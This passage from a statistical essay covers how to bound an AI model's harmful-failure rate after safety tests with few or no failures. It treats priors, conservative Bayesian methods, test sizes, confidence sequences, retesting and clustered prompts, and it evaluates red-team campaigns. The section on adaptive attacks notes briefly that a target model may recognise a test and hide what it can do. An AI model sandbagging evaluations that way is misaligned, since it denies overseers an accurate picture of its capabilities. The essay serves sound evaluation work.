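An analyst can place a 95% credible interval in more than one way. An equal-tailed interval leaves 2.5% of the posterior probability on each side. With a uniform prior and 500 passes without a failure, the posterior is Beta(1, 501), and the equal-tailed interval runs from 0.005% to 0.73%. A highest-density interval contains the values of p with the greatest posterior density. Here the density decreases as p increases, so the interval runs from 0% to 0.60%.

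The equal-tailed interval excludes zero although the test found no failures. Its lower end comes entirely from the prior, and any continuous prior would put it above zero, because an equal-tailed interval always cuts off the lowest 2.5% of the posterior distribution. A reader could easily mistake the lower end, 0.005%, for evidence that the model sometimes fails. Bowyer and colleagues' code returns equal-tailed intervals, so a developer who runs it on a test with no failures will also get a lower end above zero.

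Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, favour the interval that starts at zero. They wrote the paper after a Canadian broadcast in which someone called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute" because none had ever failed. An interval from 0% to 0.60% is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it.

Highest-density intervals have the drawback that they depend on the scale. If the analyst works with the logarithm of p, the posterior density peaks at about 0.2% and the highest-density interval no longer reaches zero. A one-sided upper bound doesn't have this problem, because 95% of the posterior probability lies below 0.60% on any scale. It is the better figure to report from a safety test, and the developer should choose it before seeing the results. Reporting a one-sided bound after a test with no failures and an equal-tailed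 interval otherwise gives worse coverage than using either one throughout. At a true failure rate of 0.6%, the two kinds of error add up and coverage falls to about 92%.

### Coverage at fixed failure rates

A credible interval comes with no promise about coverage at a particular p, but an analyst can calculate it in the same way as for any other method. These are the coverages of the one-sided 95% bounds for 500 independent trials:

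| True failure rate | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.39% | 100% | 85.8% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 91.8% |
| 0.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 0.8% | 98.2% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 96.0% | 96.0% |

After 500 trials with no failures, the 95% Jeffreys upper bound on the failure rate is 0.38%. A model whose true rate is just above that has a 14.7% chance of passing all 500 trials, in which case the bound is too low, so coverage at that rate is 85.3%. Running more trials doesn't fix this, because it lowers the bound, and a model whose rate is just above the new bound still has about a 14.7% chance of passing every trial. With 500 trials, coverage is below 95% for every rate between 0.38% and 0.60%, the range where a developer who has just seen 500 passes would most want the bound to hold.

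With a uniform prior, the upper bound after k failures in 500 trials is the same as the exact bound for k failures in 501 trials. At failure rates up to 1%, the Bayesian bound's coverage is therefore never below 94.9%.

The main simulation by Bowyer and colleagues could not have revealed a gap like the one in the Jeffreys column, because it drew the true rates from the same uniform prior that the Bayesian intervals used. Among the simulated datasets with no failures, the true rates follow exactly the posterior distribution for a clean run, so a 95% credible interval contains 95% of them. The same is true for every other number of failures, so overall coverage must be 95% apart from random error. A simulation that drew rates from the Jeffreys prior and then analysed them with the Jeffreys prior would also show 95%. Only about 1% of its draws would fall between 0.38% and 0.60%, and the full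 coverage at lower rates would help offset the misses.

Breitung and Maes call the uniform-prior interval "optimal" partly because its average coverage over all values of p equals the stated level. They note that this follows from the interval's definition, so it is weak evidence in the interval's favour. Checking a method for safety tests requires fixing p, finding the coverage at that value by calculation or by simulating many repetitions, and then repeating this as p moves in small steps past each possible bound.

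A Bayesian could reply that coverage at a fixed p does not matter, because a prior that expresses real beliefs gives the right probability for the case at hand. This is a good answer for an analyst deciding what to believe. But a published safety bound also has to be convincing to regulators and users with other beliefs, and the uniform prior helps there because its bound is nearly the same as one that requires no prior.

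### Predicting failures in later use

The posterior also gives the probability of failures in future trials. After n passes, a uniform prior leads to the posterior density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. If p were known, the chance of no failure in the next N trials would be (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over the posterior gives

∫ (n + 1)(1 − p)^(n + N) dp = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. For a single further trial this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), Laplace's rule of succession. After 500 passes, the next prompt has a 1 in 502 chance of failing. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) works out the change after a first failure. If one of the 500 trials had failed, the chance for the next prompt would be 2 in 502, a modest adjustment, while the hypothesis that the model never fails would drop to a probability of zero.

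The result is less reassuring over longer use. The chance of another 500 passes is only about 50%, and the probability of at least one failure in 10,000 user prompts of the same kind is 95.2%. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance of no failure in N further prompts is close to the square root of n/(n + N), so the probability of at least one failure in 10,000 prompts is 78%. The choice between the two default priors therefore changes the chance of no failures in 10,000 prompts from about one in 20 to more than one in five.

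Tuyl and colleagues criticise a related shortcut, which treats the "three" in the rule of three as an upper limit on the number of failures in a future test. The rule bounds the expected number of failures in a test of the same size, and the actual number can be higher. After 500 trials without a failure, a uniform prior gives about a 6% chance of more than three failures in another 500, so a 95% limit would have to be four.

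Using an upper bound as if it were the failure rate causes a different error. A developer who multiplied 0.60% by 10,000 uses would plan for 60 failures, although the posterior mean implies about 20. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds and default priors, chosen for caution, can backfire in this way when used in further predictions or decisions. Suppose the developer must choose between an old model with 3 failures in 5,000 trials and a new one with none in 500. Their upper bounds are 0.16% and 0.60%, so a choice by upper bound would favour the old model, mainly because its test was longer. The paper recommends being "candid" rather than conservative, by putting all available information into the prior and using the full posterior to make the decision.

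### Priors from earlier models and tests

A developer testing a new model usually already knows something about its failure rate. Hariri and colleagues suggest three sources of prior data: an older version of the model, the full-precision original of a compressed model, and the base model of a fine-tuned one. They demonstrate the benefit only on simulated coins and leave tests on real models to later work.

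Their algorithm adds the earlier results to the new ones at full weight. Suppose the previous version passed 2,000 prompts from the same templates without a failure. Starting from a uniform prior, the developer would have a prior of Beta(1, 2001) for the new version, and 500 more passes would give an upper bound of 0.12%, compared with 0.60% without the earlier results. If the new version instead failed three of its 500 trials, the posterior would be Beta(4, 2498), with an upper bound of 0.31%, about half the observed failure rate of 0.6%. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and the old results would then not describe the new version.

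One remedy is to discount the old data. If each earlier trial counts as a tenth of a trial, the 2,000 passes become 200. The upper bound is then 0.43% after no failures and 1.10% after three, so the new data can outweigh the old. However, the weight of one tenth is a judgement, and a developer with a product to release has an interest in setting it high. Publishing the counts and the uniform-prior bound next to the informative-prior bound at least lets readers see how much of the result comes from the prior.

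It may be enough to ask whether any plausible prior would change the decision. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) proposes reducing the expert's task to judging whether certain "borderline" priors are plausible. For the 500 passes, if the developer needs an upper bound of 0.5% and uses priors of the form Beta(a, 1), the borderline prior has an a of about 0.77. It gives failure rates below 0.1% a probability of roughly 0.5%. An expert who, before the test, thought such rates noticeably more likely than that can accept the 0.5% bound, at least among priors of this form. Making this judgment is much easier than specifying a complete distribution.

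### A lump of probability at zero

None of the continuous priors allows for a model that never fails. Each gives p = 0 a probability of zero, so each predicts that a failure will eventually happen if the model runs for long enough. An analyst who considers perfection possible can give it a probability θ of its own and spread the remaining 1 − θ uniformly. A perfect model always produces a clean run, and under the uniform part a clean run has probability 1/(n + 1). The posterior probability of perfection is therefore

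θ/(θ + (1 − θ)/(n + 1))

A prior can put some probability on a failure rate of exactly zero and spread the rest uniformly between 0 and 1. After 500 passes and no failures, a 1% prior probability of a zero failure rate rises to 83.5%, and a 10% prior probability rises to 98.2%. In the second case, the 95% upper bound is exactly 0%. This happens whenever the prior probability is above about 3.7%, and the interval then collapses to a point, much as the Wald interval does when there are no failures.

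The jump is so large because the alternative to perfection, a uniform distribution, puts most of its probability on failure rates that 500 passes rule out. If the analyst instead makes the alternative uniform between 0% and 0.1%, the 500 passes raise the probability of perfection only from 1% to 1.3%. A perfect model and one that fails once in 100,000 trials are almost equally likely to produce 500 passes, so the result depends on how the analyst divided the prior probability between them.

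For some systems, the prior can reasonably put a lump of probability on a failure rate of exactly zero. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider nuclear reactor protection software simple enough that it may contain no faults, and an assessor who is 70% confident that it has none. They also point out that driving software built on machine learning can't be expected to be free of faults. The same applies to language models, because a model that draws each word at random from its whole vocabulary gives a nonzero probability to every possible response, including the harmful ones. A lump at zero would be easier to defend for a fixed rule outside the model, such as software that blocks an agent from sending any email.

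### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zero-failure results are sensitive to details of the prior that nobody can justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako et al., 2020) argues that a complete prior distribution adds assumptions to what the assessor believes, and that with few or no failures these can make the conclusion dangerously optimistic. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 50% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.01%". Infinitely many priors are consistent with this belief, and the method reports the least favourable answer that any of them gives.

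Write ε for the rate in the partial belief, θ for the confidence in it and b for the upper limit that the model has to meet, with b above ε. For a clean run, the worst prior has only two points. It puts the favourable probability θ at ε, the highest rate the belief allows, where a clean run is least likely and so does least to support it. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, because among the unacceptable rates this one is the most compatible with a clean run. Bayes' theorem then gives a minimum confidence that p is at most b:

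θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

For the 500 passes, with θ = 0.5, ε = 0.01% and b = 1%, the probability of a clean run is 95.1% if the failure rate is 0.01% and 0.66% if it is 1%. The minimum confidence that the rate is at most 1% is therefore 0.951/(0.951 + 0.0066), or 99.3%. If the 500 trials are independent, every prior that puts half its probability on rates up to 0.01% gives at least this much confidence.

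| Required limit b | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.1% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 0.5% | 56.4% | 92.1% | 99.1% | 91.9% |
| 0.1% | 14.8% | 61.1% | 93.4% | 39.4% |
| 0.005% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |

The last row contains zeros because the partial belief does not specify how probability is distributed below 0.01%. The favourable half of the probability could lie entirely at 0.01%, and no amount of testing could then support a stricter limit. At limits of 1% and 0.5%, a 50% belief that the rate is 0.01% or less gives nearly the same confidence as a uniform prior, which puts a probability of only 0.01% on such rates. The partial belief is far more optimistic before testing, but the worst-case calculation removes most of that advantage.

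The method can require more or less testing than the classical bound. Zhao and colleagues compare it with a RAND Corporation study of how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. For 95% confidence, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who begins with 90% confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, and one who begins with 10% needs 476 million. Critics are therefore likely to question the prior confidence θ. Zhao and colleagues would base it on verification of backup safety systems and on the record of similar products. Less of both is available for language models, and an AI developer's prior confidence of 50% may be little more than a guess.

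Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much a complete prior can contribute unnoticed. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 passes give 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will all succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of p, and used the worst prior consistent with them. The number of passes required rose to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the ranges' endpoints. Around nine tenths of the apparent evidence had come from the shape of the uniform prior within those ranges. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a set of priors for a language model's failure rate, and reports the upper and lower bounds of the resulting posteriors.

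No single prior is the worst for every purpose. Suppose the developer with the 500 passes wants to know the expected failure rate and reuses the two-point prior from the confidence calculation, with points at 0.01% and 1%. The posterior mean is then 0.017%. But the worst prior for the mean has its second point at about 0.27%, where a clean run is much more likely than at 1%, and gives 0.066%, almost four times as much. Zhao and colleagues show that this kind of error always makes the result too optimistic, so each claim needs its own calculation.

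If one of the 500 trials had failed, the minimum confidence in a 1% limit would drop from 99.3% to zero. The half of the prior probability that the assessor assigns to good failure rates could all lie at a rate of exactly zero. A single failure rules out that rate, so only the unacceptable rates would remain. Salako and Muhammad regard zero confidence as the correct answer, because the assessor's limited beliefs can't exclude it. To get a positive figure, the assessor has to justify a further belief, for example that the failure rate is no lower than some small positive number.

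Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to a new version of a system, where the assessor is confident, but not certain, that the new version is at least as safe as the old. Suppose the assessor has the same 50% belief that the old model's failure rate is at most 0.01%, and a 90% belief that the new model's rate is no higher than the old one's. If the old model has passed 2,000 prompts, the minimum confidence that the new model's failure rate is within a 1% limit is 77% before the new model is tested, and 96% after it passes 200 prompts. More passes by the old model can lower this confidence. If the old model has passed 20,000 prompts, the minimum before the new model is tested is only 35%. This is because 20,000 passes without a failure are noticeably more likely if the old model never fails than if it fails once in 10,000 trials, and the case where the old model never fails is the one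 in which the new model could be worse.

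## How much a run without failures proves

A developer can use the zero-failure bound in reverse to plan a test. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less often than some target rate p, the developer solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the number of trials:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p

At 95% confidence, showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 passes without a failure. A target of 0.1% takes 2,995 passes, and 0.01% takes 29,956. For 99% confidence, ln 0.01 replaces ln 0.05 in the formula, and the first two figures rise to 459 and 4,603.

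These plans allow no failures, so they often reject good models. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a tenth of the failure rate that a 1% target allows, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials, and this model passes it 92% of the time.

### Bounding a rate, shifting a belief and comparing two models

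An upper bound describes how high one model's failure rate could be. A regulator may have other questions, such as how much a run without failures should change the belief that the model is unsafe, or whether a new model fails less often than the old one. Kaur's sample sizes for all of these aims, at a failure rate of 1%, differ by a factor of more than ten.

| Aim | Trials if the rate is 1% | Trials if the rate is 0.1% |
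|---|---|---|
| Show that the model fails less often than this | 299 | 2,995 |
| Cut the odds of this rate, against half this rate, by a factor of ten | 458 | 4,602 |
| Detect that one model has this rate and another has half of it | 3,679 per model | about 37,000 per model |

The figures for the first two aims assume a run with no failures. Those for detecting a difference assume a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of finding a real difference. A two-sided test would need 4,670 prompts per model for a failure rate of 1%. A benchmark large enough to bound a model's failure rate can therefore be far too small to show that the model improved.

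To measure the shift in belief, Kaur compares two hypotheses, an elevated failure rate p1 and an acceptable rate p0. A clean run has probability (1 − p1)^n under the first and (1 − p0)^n under the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^n

When a test is used to compare two possible failure rates, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds of the higher rate by a ratio: the probability of a run without failures at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. For a run on AdvBench's 520 prompts, this ratio is 0.77 if the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, so someone who began at even odds would still think the higher rate 44% likely. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073 and the probability drops to about 7%.

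If p0 is zero, the ratio is (1 − p1)^n, and setting it to 0.05 gives the formula for 299 trials. The usual upper bound therefore compares the elevated failure rate with a rate of zero. Comparing it with a rate half as large takes about twice as many trials to reach the same ratio.

Kaur derives the required ratio from how bad each of the two mistakes would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The developer should then release only if the odds of the elevated rate are at most 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, reaching that threshold takes 915 passes if the elevated rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

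### One failure against none

If exactly one of the n trials fails, the likelihood ratio becomes (p1/p0) × [(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^(n − 1). For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure would multiply the odds of the elevated rate by 1.54, while a clean run would divide them by only 1.30. Kaur finds that the two results shift the odds by the same factor when p1 is about 0.13%. A failure shifts them more than a clean run at lower rates and less at higher rates.

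Kaur illustrates the second case with rates of 1% and 0.5%, where a clean run carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure. But with these rates, both results favour the lower one. A rate of 1% predicts about five failures in 520 prompts, so even a test with one failure favours 0.5%, with a ratio of 0.15. Kaur notes this reversal, which happens when the elevated rate, p1, is above about 0.27%. Only when p1 is between 0.13% and 0.27% does a single failure favour the elevated rate while carrying less evidence than a clean run.

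A reproduced failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, a possibility that no run without failures can rule out.

### How far the conclusions depend on the hypotheses

These results are all for two rates that differ by a factor of two. The table gives the likelihood ratios for other pairs of rates, again with 500 independent prompts. A ratio below 1 favours the acceptable rate.

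| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.081 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.64 | 6.4 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.61 | infinite |

A clean run would be weak evidence against an elevated rate of 0.1% even if the two rates differed by more than a factor of two. Comparison with a model that never fails still gives a likelihood ratio of 0.61. The factor strongly affects the weight of a single failure and the elevated rate at which a single failure and a clean run carry equal weight. For 520 prompts, increasing the factor from two to ten raises that rate from 0.13% to 0.25%.

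Limiting the failure rate to two exact values is a strong assumption. A regulator worried about a rate of 0.1% is presumably also worried about 0.5% and 1%, which the clean run makes much less likely. If the elevated rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1% to 1%, and the acceptable rate anywhere from 0% to 0.1%, the ratio after 500 passes is 0.17. That would lower a 50% probability of an elevated rate to about 14%, although the same data barely separated 0.1% from 0.05%.

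Whether the outcomes are independent matters even more. If the 25 prompts from each template always had the same outcome, the 500 prompts would count as only 20 independent trials, and the likelihood ratio for 1% against 0.5% would be 0.90 instead of 0.081.

Kaur also argues that some failure rates are too low for any benchmark of feasible size to measure. With at most 100,000 independent prompts, a run without failures cannot halve the odds that a model has an elevated failure rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Comparing the model with one that never fails would only halve that limit, so the argument holds up well. But it assumes a fixed scoring rule. A stricter grader that also counts borderline answers could raise the failure rate enough to make it measurable.

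### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur calculated the chance that each of eight public suites would detect a difference between a model with a 1% failure rate and one with a 0.5% rate. This chance, called power, ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a SafetyBench subset with 2,100. It was 18.7% for HarmBench, with 400 prompts, and 22.6% for AdvBench. When the higher failure rate was 8%, half of the suites had adequate power.

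The suites are better suited to bounding one model's failure rate. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed for a 1% target, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass all of AdvBench 59% of the time.

Kaur assumed the same failure rates for every suite, so only sample size differs between them in these calculations. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that a model should answer, so they measure excessive refusal, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The audit therefore checks whether tests of these sizes could detect a given difference, and does not rank the suites. Correlation between prompts would lower the power figures.

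### Attacks that adapt to the model

The same formula applies to red teams that change tactics as they go, if each whole campaign counts as one trial. Kaur replaces the two failure rates with q1, the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q0, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio after n campaigns without a success is [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n.

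However high an attack's success rate, its failure is reassuring only if it succeeds more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A fixed benchmark that has to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 passes without a failure to provide as much evidence. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is 0.67, and even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one did in the first case. If it succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, a failed campaign provides no evidence.

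These rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. Kaur would estimate q1 with a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Estimating q0 requires attacks on a model known to be acceptable. If 9 of 10 campaigns succeeded against the first model and 1 of 10 against the second, the observed rates would again be 90% and 10%. But the one-sided 95% bounds are 61% (lower) for q1 and 39% (upper) for q0, which give a ratio of only 0.65. A team would need many control campaigns before it could claim much from one failed attack. The control also has to behave like the target, and it may not if the target recognises the test and hides what it can do.

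Testers often split a dangerous task for an agent into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ask what it proves if every attempt fails. In their example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, this record is still compatible with a 9% chance of success at every milestone.

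The risk then depends on what the agent loses when an attempt fails. If it has to start over, it needs four successes in a row, which at 9% each happens about once in 17,000 tries. The record shows that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports the same 1% limit for only 10 attempts. Both results assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment than it was from the prepared states, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test does not check this assumption.

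### Comparing two models when one has no failures

Suppose model A passes all 500 prompts and model B fails five of its 500. The observed difference is one percentage point, but common methods give different answers about whether it is statistically significant.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation, 95% interval for B − A | 0.13 to 1.87 points |
| Newcombe's interval, 95% | 0.05 to 2.32 points |
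| Fisher's exact test, two-sided | p-value of 0.062 |
| Two Beta posteriors, 95% interval | about 0.10 to 2.2 points |

The normal approximation adds the squared standard errors of the two rates, and A's standard error is zero, as it is in the Wald interval for a run without failures.

Fisher's exact test takes the total of five failures as given. If the models were equally safe, each failure would be about equally likely to come from either model. The chance that all five come from B is 3.1%, and the chance that all five come from the same model is 6.2%. The p-value for zero failures against five is nearly the same with 50,000 prompts per model as with 500. If one model has no failures, the other has to fail at least six times in the same number of prompts for the two-sided p-value to be below 5%.

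Newcombe's interval, published in 1998, combines the Wilson intervals for the two models. Write a and b for the observed rates, uA for the upper end of A's Wilson interval, and lB for the lower end of B's. The lower end of the interval for the difference is

(b − a) − √((b − lB)² + (uA − a)²)

The upper end uses uB and lA in the same way. For these data, uA is 0.76% and lB is 0.43%, so the clean run still adds some uncertainty.

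For the Bayesian comparison, uniform priors give posteriors of Beta(1, 501) for A's failure rate and Beta(6, 496) for B's. The analyst draws thousands of values from each posterior and subtracts them in pairs. A has the lower rate in 98.5% of the pairs, so the estimated probability that A is safer is 98.5%.

Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Altham that explains why Fisher's test is more cautious. The test's one-sided p-value equals the Bayesian probability under priors weighted as heavily as possible against the observed difference. In this example, these priors add an imaginary failure to A's record and an imaginary pass to B's, giving a 3.1% probability that A is the less safe model, compared with 1.5% under uniform priors.

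If both models have a true failure rate of 0.5%, Fisher's test at the 5% level wrongly reports a difference in only about 0.9% of comparisons of this size. This caution also makes the test miss real differences. If the true rates are 0.1% and 1%, it detects this tenfold difference just over a quarter of the time. The test suits a developer who must not wrongly claim an improvement, but someone choosing which of two models to deploy loses little by relying on the 98.5% figure.

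Bowyer and colleagues compared these kinds of methods in simulations with 3 to 100 questions per model. With few questions, intervals from the normal approximation contained the true difference far less often than they should have. Replacing the normal distribution with Student's t improved coverage, but for the smallest tests it gave intervals more than 100 percentage points wide. The Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every test size. However, as in the single-model simulation, the true rates came from the same uniform priors that the analysis used. The appendix also reports simulations with fixed rates, but none uses a failure rate below 5%.

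An analyst can also compare the models by their odds ratio, which is close to the ratio of the failure rates when both are small. If one model has no failures, the data put no upper limit on this ratio. The intervals that Bowyer and colleagues derived from Fisher's test were infinitely wide in 43.5% of datasets with three questions and in 1.9% of those with 100. Posterior sampling always gives a finite interval, but the prior determines its upper end. When one model has no failures in 500 tests and the other has five, the upper end is about 240 with uniform priors and more than 10,000 with Jeffreys priors. The difference between the failure rates depends much less on the prior and is the better quantity to report.

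Giving both models the same prompts usually makes a comparison more precise, because hard prompts affect both. It hardly helps here because Model A never failed, so there are no shared failures to cancel out. An exact test on the five prompts where the models differ has a p-value of 0.0625.

Two runs without failures do not show that the models are equally safe. If each model passed 500 prompts, Newcombe's 95% interval for the difference in their failure rates would be −0.76 to 0.76 percentage points. If A passed 500 prompts and B passed 5,000, the Bayesian method with uniform priors would give a 91% probability that B is safer, but only because B was tested on more prompts.

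Researchers who study agents already face many such cases. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) uses Wilson intervals, Newcombe's interval and Fisher's test because many of its conditions have rates of exactly 0% or 100%. It describes the 25 trials in each condition as too few to interpret alone, so it bases its claims about each model on rates pooled across conditions.

### Stopping early and adding trials

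The exact bound assumes that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose a tester instead runs prompts until the first failure, which comes at trial 400. The correct bound is then 0.75%, calculated from the 399 passes before the failure. A fixed test of 400 trials with one failure would give 1.18%. The bounds differ because the failure in a fixed test could have come at any trial, while in a test that stops at the first failure it always comes last. The tester can claim the lower bound only if they planned from the start to stop at the first failure.

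With this design, one divided by the number of trials is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. At a true rate of 0.5%, this estimate averages 2.7%, because an early failure produces a very high value.

Adding prompts after a clean start keeps the bound's coverage at 95% or more. Suppose the developer with 500 passes runs 500 more prompts and reports the exact bound for all 1,000, including any new failures. If the true failure rate is above 0.60%, the bound from the first 500 was already too low, and more testing can only correct it. If the true rate is lower, the new bound is too low no more often than in a test planned for 1,000 prompts from the start.

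Adding prompts after a failure raises the chance of passing a model that should fail. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model's failure rate is below 1% and stops as soon as the exact bound allows it. The model passes if it has no failures by trial 299, at most one by 473, at most two by 628 or at most three by 773. Each of these checks would be valid on its own, with at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose true rate is 1%. But such a model has about an 11% chance of passing at least one of the four, and it would eventually pass if the developer could keep adding trials without limit.

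The simplest remedy is to write down the number of trials and the permitted number of failures before testing starts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues set the same condition for their milestone tests, and say that a rule chosen after seeing the responses needs its own error calculation.

### Confidence sequences

A tester who wants to watch the results and stop at any time can use a confidence sequence. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines this as a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a stated probability, such as 95%, that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has that probability only at a single sample size fixed in advance.

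Robbins introduced a construction in 1970 that works well for failure counts. The tester chooses a weight function over the possible failure rates, much like a prior. After each trial, they take the weighted average of the data's probability across those rates and divide it by the data's probability under a candidate rate p. If p is the true rate, this ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1 and its expected value stays there, so the chance that it ever exceeds 20 is at most 1 in 20. The 95% interval contains every p whose ratio has not exceeded 20.

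With uniform weights, the average probability of a clean run is 1/(n + 1), so the upper end of the interval solves

(n + 1)(1 − p)^n = 0.05

After 500 passes this gives 1.83%, three times the exact bound of 0.60%. Getting the bound below 1% takes 984 passes instead of 299.

Much of that difference comes from the uniform weights, which give equal weight to failure rates that nobody expects. Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, stress that the guarantee holds for any positive weight function chosen in advance. A developer who expects rates of around 1% or less could use Beta(1, 100). The bound would then be 0.95% after 500 passes, and it would fall below 1% after 472.

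General-purpose confidence sequences can give much looser bounds when the failure rate is near zero. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one based on Hoeffding's inequality to decide when to stop sampling a model's answers. Methods of this type have to allow for the variance of a 50% failure rate, even when no failures have occurred. A simple formula of this kind from Howard and colleagues gives an upper bound of 9.1% on the failure rate after 500 passes, and it takes about 45,000 passes to bring the bound below 1%. They advise against using that formula unless simplicity is vital, and they also provide sequences that adapt to the observed variance.

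*A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests* (2016) uses Robbins's intervals to build a stopping rule, under which the tester samples until the interval excludes a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1% and uniform weights, the tester could stop after 984 passes with no failures and conclude that the model's failure rate is below 1%. Two failures in the first ten trials would be enough to conclude that it is above 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance of ever stopping is at most 5%.

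*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reduces the number of queries needed by predicting a new model's answers from older models' answers to the same benchmark. Its confidence sequence is for the average score on that fixed set of questions, so it doesn't bound the failure rate on new prompts.

Confidence sequences are also useful to outside readers. Pace and Salvan note that Robbins's intervals remain valid whatever the stopping rule, even when it is unknown. A reader who sees 500 passes and doesn't know why the developer stopped there can still use the 1.83% bound, provided the developer reported every trial.

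### Repairing and retesting

Developers often test a model, find a failure, change something and test again. If the changes don't help, this amounts to repeating the test until it shows no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has an 8.2% chance of passing all 500 independent prompts in one test, and a 57% chance of doing so at least once in ten tests.

The usual bound of 0.60% would still be true for that model. A false bound is most likely when the true rate is just above 0.60%. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of producing a clean run, and so a false bound, and ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one. A reader who sees only the clean run can't tell that the stated 95% confidence no longer applies.

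If the model has not changed, the developer should pool all the attempts. Ten 500-trial tests of a model with a 0.5% failure rate would produce about 25 failures in 5,000 trials, which would reveal the rate clearly. If each repair produces a new model, the old failures no longer measure its failure rate, and pooling could overstate that rate when the repair worked. The developer can instead divide the permitted chance of error between the attempts. With at most ten attempts and a 0.5% chance of error in each, the total chance of publishing a false bound is at most 5%. A run of 500 trials without failures then supports an upper bound of 1.05% on the failure rate.

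Each attempt also needs new prompts. A developer who repairs a model until it passes the same 500 prompts has used those prompts to build the model, so a clean run on them is poor evidence about the rest of the pool.

Rescoring the same responses can have a similar effect to retesting. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight methods of judging harmfulness to identical model outputs. The choice of method and cutoff could change the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models looked more robust. If a developer tries several graders and reports only the result from one that found no failures, the usual bound is invalid, even if the prompts were independent and their number was fixed in advance.

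## Related prompts and repeated samples within one test

Prompts from one template tend to pass or fail together because they share whatever the template adds, such as a disguise that presents a harmful request as homework. Responses to a single prompt have even more in common because they differ only through the model's random sampling. The prompts from one template, or the responses to one prompt, form a cluster.

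*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) shows how strongly unsafe responses can cluster on particular prompts. It reports results for 5,694 safety prompts and a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B. With five responses per prompt, 7.50% of responses were unsafe, and 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe response. If every response had an independent 7.5% chance of being unsafe, about 1,840 prompts would have produced one. With 150 responses per prompt, the unsafe rate was still 7.54%, but 1,554 prompts failed at least once. More than 4,000 never failed, whereas practically every prompt would have failed at least once if responses were independent.

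### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two outcomes from the same cluster. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates it for repeated runs of AI agents as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters:

ρ = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

If every template has the same failure rate, ρ is 0. If each template either always fails or never fails, ρ is 1.

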